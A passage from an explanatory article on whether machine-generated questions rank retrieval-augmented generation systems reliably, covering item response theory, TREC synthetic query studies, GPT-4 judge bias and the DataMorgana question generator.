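| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Phi-4 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.40 |

GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that all the models scored close to 100%. The questions were also unusually long, and Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the extra detail helped the models recall the answers. In a search system, that detail would also make the source chunk easier to find.

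For five of the six datasets, a language model edited the human-written questions to make them self-contained or convert them to the right format, and in most cases it also wrote the distractors. In the results above, that model was Llama 4 Maverick, and this may have increased the agreement between the human-written questions and the ones Llama 4 Maverick generated.

Question format can also affect rankings. On questions about two academic papers, two of Google's Gemma 3 models ranked in the middle on multiple choice but beat all the others when they had to answer in their own words.

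Neither study used an index, so source leakage couldn't affect the rankings. It also couldn't affect the closed-book scores in the Argonne study, where agreement was high too. These results are good evidence that generated questions can be used to compare what models already know, provided the question writer is good, but weaker evidence that they can be used to compare RAG systems.

### Item response theory

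Counting correct answers gives every question the same weight, even if all systems get it right or its marked answer is wrong. Guinet and colleagues tried to improve their generated exams with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each system and the properties of each question together:

Chance of a correct answer = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + e^(−*d*(θ − *b*)))

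θ is the system's ability, and *b* is the question's difficulty on the same scale. *g* is the chance of guessing correctly. *d* is the question's discrimination, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

Suppose a question has *g* = 0.25 and *d* = 1. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 91% for a system two units more able and falls to 34% for a system two units less able. With *d* = 3, those last two chances become almost 100% and about 25%, so the question separates the stronger system from the weaker one much better.

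Guinet and colleagues split each system's ability into three parts:

θ = θ(model) + θ(search method) + θ(examples in the prompt)

This lets a developer compare the benefit of better search with that of a larger model. The table gives both benefits for the four exams, in units of ability that can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Exam | Best search method instead of none | Llama 2 70B instead of Mistral 7B |
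|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting guides | 0.43 | 1.38 |
| StackExchange | 2.45 | 0.99 |
| Research abstracts | 1.34 | 0.98 |
| Company filings | 1.51 | 0.66 |

On three of the four exams, adding search made more difference than using the larger model. But all the questions came from the documents being searched, so the estimated ability of a search method includes any benefit from source leakage. Item response theory can't separate that benefit from the method's actual ability because it uses only the pattern of right and wrong answers on the same exam.

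It could even make the problem worse. Guinet and colleagues measure how much a question helps to estimate ability with its information:

Information = *d*² × ((*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*))² × (1 − *p*) / *p*

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, as given by the first formula. At *p* = 62.5% and *g* = 25%, a question with *d* = 1 has an information of 0.15, and one with *d* = 2 has 0.60. They repeatedly fit the model and discarded questions with low discrimination, which made three of the exams steadily more informative, but the results for company filings were uneven.

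This procedure keeps the lettuce question in the exam. The question has high discrimination because systems that find the source chunk nearly always choose 31% as the answer, while the others guess. The question about cold frames has lower discrimination because some models can answer it without search and others fail even with the paper's sentence in the prompt. Discarding questions with low discrimination could therefore leave an exam that better measures the ability to find source chunks but predicts performance on independent questions less well.

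Guinet and colleagues discuss how hard it is to evaluate an evaluation method, but they don't compare their rankings with those from human-written exams. Their method can show that an exam separates systems consistently, but a consistent ranking can still be wrong for other questions.

### Generated queries in search competitions

The largest comparisons come from TREC, an annual program in which research teams run their search systems on shared tests. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 systems from TREC 2023 on 51 real and 31 generated queries. GPT-4 and a smaller model, T5, wrote the generated queries from passages in the collection.

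The results depended on who decided which passages were relevant:

| Relevance judgments for the generated queries | Tau with the ranking on real queries | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.82 | About 9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.86 | About 7% |
| Only the source passage counts as relevant | 0.16 | About 42% |

With full judgments, the generated queries ranked the systems almost as the real queries did, although scores were higher on the generated ones. When only the source passage earned credit, the ranking was little better than random. For the average generated query, the experts had found more than 70 passages that were at least somewhat related, so a good system could easily rank a different useful passage first.

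Measuring search by how often it finds the source chunk, as many benchmarks made from a corpus do, can give misleading results. Multiple-choice accuracy is less prone to this problem because a system can get the right answer from another passage. But if only one passage contains the answer, both methods measure much the same thing.

Experts also kept only 31 of the 97 generated queries, removing those that seemed unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages. They would probably have dropped the lettuce question because so few documents report the finding. The high agreement may therefore not apply to benchmarks full of questions about single results.

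*Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025) reports very similar scores on the real queries and on the full set of real and generated queries. Some of this similarity is expected, because 51 of the 82 queries in the full set are the real ones.

Two other studies with high agreement mainly test machine-made relevance judgments rather than generated questions. *SynDL* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tau of 0.86 between rankings based on human and GPT-4 judgments for 37 systems. *STCALIR* (2026), on Algerian legal documents, reports 0.82 to 0.89 for 11 systems.

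#### Do these tests favor language models?

If GPT-4 writes the queries and judges the results, systems that use GPT models could have an advantage. In 2024, Rahmani and colleagues found little or no sign of this. But using the same competition, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* that generated tests often overestimated systems built on language models, especially when GPT-4 also judged relevance.

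They used a statistical model to separate the effects of the judge, the query and the type of system. The table gives changes in two common measures of search quality, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Effect | NDCG | MAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges instead of people | +0.207 | +0.069 |
| Further change for GPT-based systems | +0.018 (not significant) | +0.032 |
| Further change for systems using both T5 and GPT | +0.003 (not significant) | −0.027 |

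GPT-4 inflated scores for systems in general by much more than the extra 0.032 it gave GPT-based systems. This supports the argument that scores can be too high while the order is mostly right. But the extra 0.032 could still reverse the order of two systems with close scores, and those are the ones a developer most needs help choosing between. The analysis covers a single competition with 82 queries, so the size of the bias could be quite different elsewhere.

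### Choosing the mix of questions

If generated questions rank systems badly because they are too long or too close to the source's wording, developers could generate different ones. *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes DataMorgana, a tool that lets developers choose the mix of question types. For each question, the tool picks a document at random, then draws a category from each of several lists according to probabilities the developer sets. A language model then writes a question that fits the document and categories.

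The default lists include the user's expertise, whether the question has a short factual answer, and whether it looks like a sentence or a web search. Another list determines whether the question borrows the document's wording. For a document that gives the Amazon's "average discharge", a question can repeat that phrase or ask how much water runs through the river.

A developer could test the rankings by generating half the questions in the document's wording and half in different words, then ranking the systems on each half. If BM25 comes first on one half and last on the other, the ranking depends on the wording.

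More control may make some questions worse. A language model judged 89% of DataMorgana's questions about coronavirus research answerable from their source documents, compared with 98% for questions from a plain prompt. Filice and colleagues show that the tool produces more varied questions, but they don't test whether those questions rank systems the way real questions would.

Researchers have already used benchmarks generated from a corpus to compare competing systems. According to *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025), the organizers generated an unseen test from web pages, with questions in the style of novices, experts, researchers and journalists. *LiveRAG* (2025) describes a public set of 895 questions, whose difficulty its developers estimated by applying item response theory to the participating systems' results.

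Kucia and Gawlik object that tools like DataMorgana still rely on the developer's assumptions about what users will ask. DataMorgana also requires each question to be answerable from its document, so it wouldn't produce questions like the 157 from students that had no fixed source. Because every question still comes from an indexed document, changing a question's style can reduce source leakage but not eliminate it.

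### What the ranking is for

Generated questions are a reasonable start for tuning search on a fixed corpus if users will ask about facts in that corpus. They can show that a setting fails badly or that a whole section of the corpus is hard to find. They are less reliable for choosing between BM25, dense retrieval and a combination, because wording borrowed from the corpus can favor one of them. The telecom developers who tuned chunk length on generated questions faced a similar risk. A developer could use generated questions to narrow the options to two or three, then choose among them based on real questions, speed and cost.

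Choosing a model requires more caution. Closed-book rankings have been reliable when a capable model, or several together, wrote the questions. The evidence is mixed when models use search, and the generated test may favor the model that wrote it. A developer should therefore use a question writer unrelated to the models under test and confirm the choice on independent questions, especially if the leading scores are all near 90%.

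The argument that a benchmark made from the corpus can still rank systems correctly gives the least support to claims that retrieval improves a system's knowledge of a field. A retrieval gain is the difference between a model's scores with and without search, and source leakage can raise only the score with search. Leakage can therefore reverse the order of the two. GPT-4's results on the MIRAGE benchmark fit this pattern, since search helped on questions taken from paper titles but not on exam questions.
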